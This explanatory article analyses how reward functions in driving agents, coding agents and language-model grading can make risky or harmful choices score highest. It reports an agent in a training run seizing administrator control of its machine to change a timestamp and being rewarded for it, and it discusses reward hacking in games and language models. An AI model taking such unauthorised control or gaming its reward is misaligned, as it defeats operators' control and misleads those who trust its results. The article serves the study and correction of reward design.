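# Reward structures that encourage risky behaviour in autonomous agents, and how to find and change them

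## Reward, expected return and the meanings of risk

An autonomous agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task. Some agents steer cars or place orders on a stock exchange. Others are language models, the technology behind chatbots, that can use software tools to write code, browse websites or run commands for a user. Developers commonly write a rule that scores the agent's behaviour or its results, then train or program the agent to maximise that score. If the rule is badly chosen, the highest-scoring action may be dangerous, and the better the agent is at raising its score, the more reliably it will take that action.

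### Reward, return and policy

A reward function gives an agent a single number for what it does or brings about. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) write it as r(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. If the same action can turn out differently, r(s, a) stands for the average reward.

The agent's way of choosing actions in each situation is its policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, define a policy as a mapping from each situation to probabilities over actions, so a driving policy might brake 95 times in 100 in a given situation and swerve the other five. One attempt at a task produces a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and the sum of those rewards is the return. Because traffic, weather and the policy's own randomness differ from one attempt to the next, the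 return differs too. The expected return is its average over all the ways an attempt could go, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E[G], where G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here π is the policy, G is the return and T is the number of steps. Many systems also discount later rewards, shrinking them by a constant factor at each step, but this makes no difference to the examples below.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. The agent tries actions, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase expected return. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the agent the right action, but this also means that training reflects what the designers want only to the extent that the reward function captures it.

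### How a language-model agent learns from task scores

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, applies this vocabulary to language models by treating the model as the policy. The situation is the information available to the model, such as the user's request and the output of earlier commands. An action is either a piece of text or a call to a tool. The model receives a reward for completing the task, sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero otherwise.

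The Chinese company DeepSeek has published one version of the procedure in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program scored every answer on whether it was correct, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

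A = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how much the 16 rewards differ from one another. Suppose four answers are correct and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive values more probable and the others less probable. Over many rounds, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

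R1-Zero answered questions without using tools. Developers train coding agents in much the same way, but with a test suite in place of the answer key. The agent receives a codebase and a description of a bug, edits the code over many steps, and submits the result. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward as a product, R = o₁ × o₂ × … × o_m, where each o is 1 if a hidden test passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the reward zero. *SWE-Master* (2026), another coding-agent project, uses the same definition.

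An outcome-only reward depends on whether the agent completed the task and ignores how. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that such rewards give every step of a run identical credit, and so cannot separate useful steps from redundant or mistaken ones. If an agent switches off a security check at step 12 and passes all the tests at step 40, training makes both steps more likely. If all the attempts at a task fail, they all earn zero, and Xu and colleagues note that the agent then learns nothing from the comparison within the group.

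### A delivery vehicle

The arithmetic of expected return is easiest to follow with very few outcomes. Consider a driverless delivery vehicle, a simplified version of a comparison that Knox and colleagues use. It can stay parked, which scores 0. If it sets out, it either arrives, for +10, or crashes, for −20. Write p for the chance of arriving. The expected return of driving is

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

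which is greater than zero whenever p is greater than 2/3. A vehicle with a 70% chance of arriving therefore maximises its expected return by setting out, although it will crash on three trips in ten. The value 2/3 is the indifference point of this reward function, the success probability at which the gamble and the safe option rank equally.

If the designer scores a crash at −10,000 and changes nothing else, driving is worth 10p − 10,000(1 − p), and the indifference point moves to 10,000/10,010, or about 99.9%. The vehicle should then stay parked unless its estimated chance of a crash is below about one in a thousand.

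| Chance of arriving | Expected return of driving, crash = −20 | Expected return of driving, crash = −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | −4,995 |
| 80% | +4 | −1,992 |
| 99% | +9.7 | −90.1 |
| 99.9% | +9.97 | −0.01 |
| 99.99% | +9.997 | +8.999 |

The road, the sensors and the vehicle's skill are the same in both columns. Changing one number in the reward function switches the choice from driving to parking at both 80% and 99%.

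An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks options by their average outcome and ignores their spread. With the crash at −20, it ranks a trip with an 80% chance of success equally with a guaranteed 4 points. Such an agent can still act cautiously, but only if the crash penalty is large enough.

Heavy penalties can also stop an agent from acting. A vehicle that arrives 99% of the time never leaves the depot if the penalty for a crash is 10,000. A similar problem can arise in software, where some developers replace the all-or-nothing test score with the share of tests passed. Most tests in a typical suite check features that already work, so an agent that changes nothing scores close to the maximum. If 98 of 100 tests pass at the start, doing nothing earns 0.98, while a patch that fixes the fault but breaks five old features earns 0.95. Xu and colleagues found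 that this imbalance can discourage agents from making any changes.

### What "risky" can mean

People call an agent's behaviour risky for largely unrelated reasons, and reducing one kind of risk may not reduce the others.

In finance and statistics, "risk" usually refers to spread, so an option is risky if its outcomes vary widely. Knox and colleagues mention a video game in which an agent can take one action that is certain to finish the level, or stay to collect more points and possibly die when time runs out. Staying is risky in this sense, but it hurts nobody, and the player is free to make either choice.

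Safety engineers more often use "risk" to mean a real chance of serious harm, which does not require any spread in returns. Suppose the delivery vehicle earns 5 points for each kilometre of progress, and a fault guarantees that it will crash at kilometre five. It collects 25 points, loses 20 for the crash and ends on +5, which beats the 0 for staying parked. The result is the same on every trip, so there is no gamble, and the dispatcher authorised the journey, but the harmful action still scores higher than the harmless one. Of nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check in this way, seven ranked a drive ending in a certain crash above leaving the vehicle parked.

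"Risky" can also describe an agent that acts outside what its operators authorised, which is called a violation below. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, gives an example from the company's own training runs. An agent was told to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and to make the post's "updated" time read a certain value. The page it was using had no control for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator privileges, rewrote a system file to give itself full control of the machine, and changed the time from there. It earned a positive reward. A false timestamp on a test site is hardly a serious harm, and once the agent controlled the machine there was little doubt that it would succeed. Its action was a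 violation because nobody had given it permission to take over the machine.

Expected return does not measure spread. Harm changes it only by the amount the designer assigned, and not at all if the designer left harm out. A violation lowers it only if the reward includes a penalty for that violation and some mechanism detects it.

### Risks that do not come from the reward

An agent can act recklessly even when its reward function is sound. If the delivery vehicle's crash penalty is −20 and its true chance of arriving on an icy morning is 50%, driving has an expected return of −5, so the reward function ranks parking higher. The vehicle may still set out because its cameras miss the ice and it estimates a 90% chance of arriving, which gives an expected return of +7. Or its training may have included too few icy mornings for the policy to learn that parking is better. If a language model plans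 the trips, it may read "deliver by noon unless the bridge is frozen" and overlook the condition. In each case, a more competent vehicle with the same reward function would have stayed parked.

By contrast, on a morning when the true chance of arriving is 80%, driving has an expected return of +4. Even a vehicle with perfect sensors, unlimited training and a flawless grasp of its instructions would set out, although one in five such trips ends in a crash. The reward itself favours this risk, so greater competence only makes the vehicle take it more consistently.

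Published research often makes it hard to tell whether a policy that crashes frequently does so because training failed to maximise the reward or because it succeeded. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Only three reported the return that their trained policies achieved, which readers need to distinguish between these explanations.

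Changing an agent's behaviour by changing its reward also does not by itself show that the old reward was at fault. On the icy morning, the vehicle that wrongly puts its chance of avoiding a crash at 90% would stay parked if the crash penalty were 10,000, because it would then estimate the value of driving at −991. The larger penalty would compensate for the misjudgement, but that would not show that the old penalty had caused the crash. This is one reason why establishing the cause of an incident takes more than a before-and-after comparison.

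### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

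Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) explains the result as a side effect of intermediate rewards, which designers add because an agent learns slowly when the only reward comes at the finish. These rewards can change which policy is best, and in this game the best policy became going in circles. Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective. OpenAI reports that the behaviour is present in all current frontier language models.

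Reward hacking and danger can occur together, as they would if the boat were real, but neither implies the other. A delivery vehicle that earned points for distance could exploit its reward function by driving slowly round an empty car park, which would endanger nobody. The vehicle that sets out with an 80% chance of arriving attempts the intended delivery by the intended road, but crashes on one trip in five. A search for loopholes in its reward function would find none, because the designer meant to reward arrival. The vehicle takes the risk because the function's penalty for a crash is too small.

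## How much risk a reward function accepts

Any reward function that counts both success and harm sets an exchange rate between them, whether or not the designer chose one. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, was released in 2017 with a reward function for training cars. The car earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points if a collision wrecked it completely. At that rate, a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress makes up for wrecking the car. It is hard to believe anyone intended this. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at their driving rewards. All eight teams that explained their process, including CARLA's, had adjusted the numbers by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

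### Finding the indifference point

A designer can work out the exchange rate by comparing the returns of three trips: one that succeeds, one that fails, and a safe alternative such as staying parked. The indifference point is the success probability p that solves

G(safe) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

which gives

p = [G(safe) − G(failure)] / [G(success) − G(failure)]

The remaining probability, 1 − p, is the reward function's risk tolerance, the highest chance of harm at which it still ranks acting above not acting. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns −5 and a crash returns −10. Then p is 5/20, or 0.25, and the reward function ranks driving above parking if more than one trip in four succeeds. If a crash scores higher than staying parked, the equation has no solution between 0 and 1, and driving ranks above parking even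 when a crash is certain.

Accident statistics count crashes per kilometre, so the probability needs converting. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues assume that the crash comes halfway, which adds half a trip:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

With p = 0.25 and a trip of 1 km, that is 0.83 km per crash.

The ratio p/(1 − p) also equals the loss from a crash divided by the gain from a success, both measured relative to parking. In the illustration a crash loses 5 and a success gains 15, so one success balances three crashes. To require 1,000 successes per crash, a designer must make the loss 1,000 times the gain.

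### Driving rewards from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on RL for autonomous driving, made up of every one they found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected driving venues. They chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one paper had fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and rules for ending an episode. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten rewards, and the table shows four of these. CIRL (2018) trained cars in CARLA, a 2018 study trained them to cross intersections, and LeTS-Drive (2019) trained them to move through crowds of pedestrians.

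| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Km per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none: a certain crash beats parking |
| CIRL | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | none: a certain crash beats parking |
| Intersections | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the survey's appendix prints −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value produces the published indifference point.)

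Of the nine rewards, only those from the intersection study and LeTS-Drive ranked staying parked above driving to a certain crash. Knox and colleagues compared these two with an estimated crash rate for drunk teenage drivers. They took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst of any age group, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 raises the risk. None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than that. LeTS-Drive's was the most cautious, and it still ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. On LeTS-Drive's 40-metre trips, matching the teenagers' rate would take around 50,000 successes per crash, and the reward would have to score a crash at about −4.4 million to require that.

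To calculate these figures, Knox and colleagues usually assumed a trip of 1 km where a paper gave no length, and they left out discounting. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards hardly apply. But no plausible trip length would close a 2,000-fold gap. A more important limit is that the survey covers research rewards for simulators, published between 2017 and 2020, so it does not show how companies score the cars they put on public roads.

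### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

More recent research rewards have similar trade-offs. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If parking scores 0, the indifference point is a 29% chance of arriving (10/35) when the risk is hitting a vehicle, and 37.5% (15/40) when it is hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Driving therefore still scores higher on average than parking when the car has a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian and otherwise arrives. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a car crossing an intersection earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 50 for a collision, so the indifference point is a one-in-three chance of success. These calculations leave out both rewards'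 moment-to-moment terms for things like speed and smoothness, and any safety limit that training applies outside the reward.

Some researchers deliberately vary the size of the collision penalty relative to the reward for reaching the goal. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), reaching the goal is worth 1, and the fixed part of the collision penalty is a random number between 0 and 3, so the indifference point can lie anywhere from 0 to 75%, before a further penalty for speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, do much the same to fill their simulated streets with different kinds of driver, from cars that avoid collisions above all else to cars that largely ignore them. For testing, the researchers set every penalty to its maximum.

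In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) made the penalty for a crash very small. Their car earns up to 100 points for the share of its route that it completes, and a collision ends the trip and loses the car 1 point. A car that crashes halfway scores 49 and one that never moves scores 0, so crashing scores higher than never moving once the car has covered more than 1% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty low so that a car early in its training would not lose points for starting to drive. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) went further and limited the collision penalty to half the reward earned so far, so that a crash could never pull a trip's total below zero.

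CaRL is among the most reckless rewards in this section by the indifference-point test, but the car trained with it drove fairly carefully. On a CARLA benchmark its vehicle-collision rate was 0.36, against 2.42 for Roach, an earlier RL driver with a more complicated reward, and its pedestrian-collision rate was 0.01 against 0.45. This is because a car already under way is choosing between ways of driving. If it crashes halfway along the route, it loses the remaining 50 points and 1 more as a penalty. Overtaking a slow vehicle with a 1% chance of a crash therefore has an expected loss of 0.51 points, while waiting behind it loses almost nothing.

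The indifference point therefore describes how the reward ranks a dangerous trip against no trip when those are the only choices, as on an icy morning. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because even a lenient reward may favour a safe way of finishing the task if one exists and the agent can find it. Gigaflow, the system from which Sisask and colleagues took most of their reward terms, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

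### Harms left out

A reward function that omits a harm gives that harm a weight of zero. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no penalty for driving over stop lines, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Each car earned 0.00025 for every tenth of a second of movement, so it would have lost 0.0075 by halting for three seconds. At the strictest setting, the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second was 2. If we ignore discounting and the reward lost after a crash, stopping increases the expected reward only if it lowers the probability of such a collision by more than 0.0075/2, or about 0.4 percentage points.

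The trained cars behaved much as we would expect from this sum. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and found that the cars stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 62% of the violations there was nobody to give way to. In another 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

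A reward function can also penalise a harm but not the near misses that come before it. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars without telling it how thick they were. Each step reduced the reward by 0.05, and each step inside a pillar reduced it by a further 0.2, so the arm lost more reward by taking a five-step detour (0.25) than by cutting through a pillar for one step (0.2). There was no penalty for passing close to a pillar without touching it. The arm learned to clear the pillars by 9.6 mm on average, and when Hao increased their radius from 30 to 55 mm, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision fell from 92.5% to 9.5%. With an added penalty that grew as the arm approached a pillar, the average clearance was 47.9 mm and the success rate with 55 mm pillars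 was still 89.4%.

### Bonuses for progress

Bonuses for speed or distance accumulate at every step, while a crash penalty usually applies once. In CIRL, a car received a reward equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second and lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, it would regain those points in less than a fifth of a second. Over a kilometre at that speed, it would gain 36,000 points, enough to offset the penalties for hitting 360 pedestrians.

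A progress bonus can be harmful even when it is small compared with the reward for finishing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves from a waiting state, worth 0, through an intermediate stage, worth −1, to a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the waiting state for a long time. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the designer encourages progress by changing the intermediate reward from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the value of the goal, the agent can earn 5 per step by staying there for ever, but only 1.03 per step by completing the cycle. An agent that maximises this reward therefore never finishes, and it loses a point at every step by the designer's real measure.

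### Late harm and early endings

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. Harm often arrives later than the benefit of the action that caused it, so discounting shrinks the harm more. CIRL used γ = 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second. At that rate, a 100-point penalty for a collision five seconds (50 steps) away counts for only half a point, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. Adding the reward lost from all the driving that the crash would cut short brings the loss to about 4 points, which is less than the 10 points earned by going 10 km/h faster for a single step.

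The more common choice of γ = 0.99 discounts the penalty much less. The same collision counts for about 60 points when it is five seconds away, but only a quarter of a point when it is a minute away. If the car can still brake later, the penalty will count for more as the collision gets closer. Discounting is most harmful when an early action, such as entering a bend too fast, makes a later crash unavoidable.

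Training also divides experience into episodes, and the return leaves out any harm that happens after an episode ends. Suppose a car takes a corner recklessly, collects 0.25 for reaching a waypoint at 19 seconds, and will crash at 21 seconds for a penalty of 2. The manoeuvre scores +0.25 if the episode ends at 20 seconds, but −1.75 if it continues past the crash. Sisask and colleagues, whose episodes last 20 to 40 seconds, address this by adding a learned estimate of future reward when an episode is cut off.

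A similar problem arises when an agent can collect almost all of its reward before the episode ends. Jaeger and colleagues also trained their car on nuPlan, a simulator whose scenes always last 15 seconds. A fast car could complete its route early and then had almost no reward left to lose by crashing. They found that cars trained this way drove aggressively and put less weight on avoiding collisions. To counter this, they assigned 60 of the 100 available points to survival, spread evenly over the 150 frames of a scene. A car that crashes three seconds before the end then loses 12 points, 0.4 for each of the 30 remaining frames.

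Ending an episode when the agent crashes usually discourages crashing, because the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. But if every step carries a penalty, crashing early can lose the agent less than continuing. In early runs where a collision ended the attempt, Hao's arm, trained without the proximity penalty, collided 100% of the time. Hao describes this as a failure to learn, and the step penalty is a likely reason. An arm that wanders for the full 100 steps without finding the goal loses 5 points in step penalties alone, while one that hits a pillar at step 10 loses 0.5 in step penalties and 0.2 for the collision.

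Letting the agent carry on after a crash also causes a problem, because the next reward can outweigh the penalty. In the work of Sisask and colleagues, a collision ends a car's run only if the car's penalty setting is at least 0.5. A car with a setting of 0.1 that hits something at 10 metres per second loses 0.2, but can then earn 0.25 by driving on to the next waypoint. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a compromise in which a crashed car stays in the simulation but halts on the spot, so it can make no further progress.

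### Whether heavy penalties keep a vehicle parked

The obvious correction is a much larger crash penalty. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a beginner crashes so often that, under a realistic penalty, it would correctly learn that it is not fit to drive. It would then stay parked, gather no experience and never improve. Suppose arriving is worth 10, the crash penalty is 20, and a beginner arrives on 30% of its trips and crashes on the rest. Its expected return from driving is 3 − 14 = −11, so parking, which earns 0, is better.

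Several experiments have produced cars that hardly move, but the size of the collision penalty was not always the cause. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, retrained several published reward designs in CARLA. One gave −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and its car covered 14 metres per episode. Driving could never raise the score, so parking would have been optimal however small the penalty. Another design combined a collision penalty with a bonus for speed, and its car averaged 25 km/h and had 2.71 collisions per kilometre. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because it was rewarded for standing still whenever the light was red, and waiting carried no risk of a collision.

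*OptLayer* (2017) gives the objection more direct support. With a collision penalty of 20, its agent never learned to avoid obstacles, and with a penalty of 1,000 it collided less but also explored less. Hao's results are evidence against the objection. Raising the arm's collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut collisions at the original pillar size from 6.5% to 1.0%, and the arm still reached its goal safely in 90% of attempts. The arm lost points for every step it spent away from its goal, so it had no incentive to stand still. Whether a heavy penalty stops an agent from moving thus depends on what the agent earns by doing nothing and how competent it already is.

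Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually during training. The novice that arrives on 30% of its trips will drive if the crash penalty is 2, since its expected reward, 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2, is positive. Once it arrives 90% of the time, driving is worthwhile at any penalty below 90, and at 99.95% the limit is almost 20,000. The low penalties are temporary, and training ends with the trade-off between arrivals and crashes that the designer wants on the road.

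Some training methods penalise collisions more heavily as the agent improves. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) began with no collision penalty and increased it after the agent had learned to follow a path. But each increase changed the returns that the algorithm was learning to predict, which made its training targets noisy. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains four-legged robots to cross cluttered spaces, instead changes how often a collision ends an attempt. Early in training, a robot that hits something can usually carry on exploring. As it reaches its goal more reliably, a collision becomes more likely to end the attempt and bring a penalty.

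## Scoring rules that make a gamble worth taking

A designer can measure every harm correctly and still make gambling the best-scoring choice. Scoring rules often count only part of a loss, reward only results above a target, or compare a result with others. If x is the result of an attempt, such as the value of a delivery minus any damage, and f(x) is the reward it earns, a risk-neutral agent picks the option with the highest average f(x). Unless f is a straight line, this may not be the option with the highest average x.

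### Capped losses

Suppose the delivery vehicle's crash does 20 points of damage, and the operator records the damage accurately, but no trip can score below −2. The expected return of driving becomes

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

which is positive whenever the chance of arriving is above 1/6. With the damage counted in full, the indifference point was 2/3. A vehicle with a 30% chance of arriving now expects 1.6 points from setting out, although the average result of such a trip is −11. Other people bear the difference.

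A cap also removes any reason to limit damage once the loss reaches the cap. If the vehicle cannot avoid hitting either a fence, for 3 points of damage, or a wall, for 20, both choices score −2. The 2022 driving reward that limited the collision penalty to half the points earned so far has such a cap, and so does any penalty that can take away only the credit for the task itself.

The same problem arises in company finance, where limited liability means that owners can lose no more than they invested. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why entrepreneurs do not run large firms almost entirely on borrowed money. Part of their answer is that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had invested $10,000. The owner would have a strong incentive to make unlikely bets with large payoffs, because he would keep most of the gains while the creditors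 bore most of the losses. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you are liable for only a small stake.

Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two projects. One returns 110 for certain. The other returns 200 or nothing on a coin flip, for an average of 100. After repaying the debt, the owner keeps 10 from the first project and an average of 50 from the second, so the owner prefers the second even though it is worth less. The lenders get back 100 from the first and an average of 50 from the second. Lenders can foresee this and refuse the loan or monitor the firm, but a pedestrian has no say in how a vehicle's reward caps its losses.

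### Why option-like pay may not make a manager bolder

Many companies pay managers partly in stock options, which gain value as the share price rises above a set level and are worth nothing below it. *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (Stephen Ross, 2004) showed that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse manager more willing to gamble, and that options can make some managers more cautious even though they cap the managers' losses.

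Suppose a manager has no other wealth, and their satisfaction is the square root of their pay. They can make the company worth 100 for certain, or take a gamble that makes it worth 140 or 70 with equal probability. If the manager owned the whole company, the safe choice would give a satisfaction of 10 and the gamble an average of 10.1, so the manager would gamble. If the manager instead held an option that pays the amount by which the company's value exceeds 80, the safe choice would pay 20, for a satisfaction of 4.5. The gamble would pay 60 or nothing, for an average satisfaction of 3.9, so the manager would turn it down. The option removes the losses below 80, but a manager who gambles has an even chance of getting nothing.

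In general, if f is a smooth pay schedule, the manager's aversion to risk in the company's results is

A(f(x)) × f′(x) − f″(x) / f′(x)

Here A is the manager's own risk aversion at a given level of pay, f′ is the slope of the schedule and f″ is its curvature. An option-like schedule curves upwards, so the second term makes the manager more willing to take risks. The first term can outweigh this effect if the schedule leaves the manager at a level of pay where they are more risk-averse, or makes pay more sensitive to results.

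For a risk-neutral agent, A is zero, so the first term disappears and nothing offsets the curvature. Under the same option, a risk-neutral agent expects 30 from the coin flip and 20 from the safe choice, so it gambles. It would even accept a coin flip between 130 and 60, which averages 95 rather than the certain 100, because the option would pay 25 on average, still more than 20. Ross's result is therefore no reason to expect caution from an agent trained to maximise expected return.

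An agent's attitude to risk also matters to anyone who borrows a reward scheme from executive pay. *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* models shareholders who want a risk-averse chief executive to take more risks. The best contract in the model protects the executive from losses when results are bad, and the model explains the actual contracts of 1,707 executives much better than one without risk-taking incentives. This protection makes sense because it counteracts the executive's caution, which a risk-neutral agent doesn't have.

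### Pass marks

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if its result reaches 100 and 0 otherwise. It can choose a guaranteed result of 90, or flip a coin between 120 and 40. The coin flip has a lower average result, 80, but its expected reward is 0.5, while the guaranteed 90 earns 0.

The incentive reverses above the pass mark. A trading program that must end the day at least 100 ahead would take that coin flip if it stood at 90 just before the close. If it stood at 105, it would stop trading, and would turn down even a coin flip that would leave it at either 300 or 99. The table gives the chance of reaching 100 when results follow a bell curve.

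| Average result | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

Under a pass mark, an agent that expects to fall short gains from more variable results, while one that expects to pass gains from less variable results. The same program can therefore look cautious in testing, where its targets are easy, and reckless in use when it falls behind. A pass mark also gives the same score for missing by 1 point as for missing by 10,000.

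The standard reward for coding agents is a pass mark, giving 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cautious patch is certain to pass exactly nine of ten tests, while a sweeping rewrite has a 5% chance of passing all ten and otherwise breaks the program. The patch earns 0 and the rewrite earns 0.05 on average, so the reward favours the rewrite even if the developer would prefer the patch.

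### Ranking and best-of-several scoring

Ranking rewards an agent for beating its rivals, whatever the margin. Suppose ten agents compete for one prize, with ties shared. Each can score a guaranteed 90, or take a gamble that scores 100 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If all ten play safe, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. An agent that switches to the gamble raises its chance to three in ten, although its average score falls from 90 to 30. With these numbers, gambling gives an agent a better chance than playing safe, however many of the others gamble. If all ten gamble, each again has a one-in-ten chance, but the average score is 30 instead of 90.

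Economists call pay by rank a tournament. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that prizes for rank can motivate workers as well as pay for output does. Contestants in the paper's basic model choose only how hard to work. If they can also choose how much risk to take, as the ten agents can, rewarding only first place encourages them to take more risk.

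Best-of-several scoring has a similar effect even when the agent has no rivals. The agent makes several attempts and earns the score of the best one. Suppose one method always scores 60, and another scores 100 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Over n attempts, the second method's expected best score is 100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

| Attempts | Best score, steady method | Expected best score, risky method |
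|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 59 |
| 8 | 60 | 83 |
| 16 | 60 | 97 |

The risky method is no better at 16 attempts than at one. Its average is still 20, but the scoring discards the failures.

Developers sometimes reward the best of several attempts on purpose. Training on average reward tends to settle on the first method that works fairly well, and a method that fails four times in five may disappear before the agent has had a chance to get better at it. Best-of-several scoring keeps the agent trying such methods, which helps with hard problems that the usual approach never solves. This is reasonable when a failed attempt uses only computing time and a reliable check, such as a program that verifies proofs, can pick out the success. It is much harder to justify when every attempt has consequences. If an agent made eight deliveries by the risky method, an average of 6.4 would fail,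 and a successful delivery would not undo those failures. A developer could still use best-of-several scoring in a simulator and then finish the training on average results, with every failure counted.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Many tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

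Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model trained to predict text will make errors even if the text contains none, because some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. On any question, some guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know", whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one probability must be above zero.

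"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests coding agents on real software faults. An agent that reports that it can't fix a fault gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch, and would do so even if the fault had no legitimate fix.

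Grading affects behaviour partly through the choices developers make. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, cautions that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive is more direct when a developer uses the same grading as a training reward, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

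The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose L. Answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets L / (1 + L) = t and solves for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) The designer can get the same result by giving no points for a wrong answer and t points for "I don't know", where t is the threshold as a decimal. This is the same indifference-point calculation as in the delivery vehicle example, with abstaining in place of parking.

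### Telling a model the penalty

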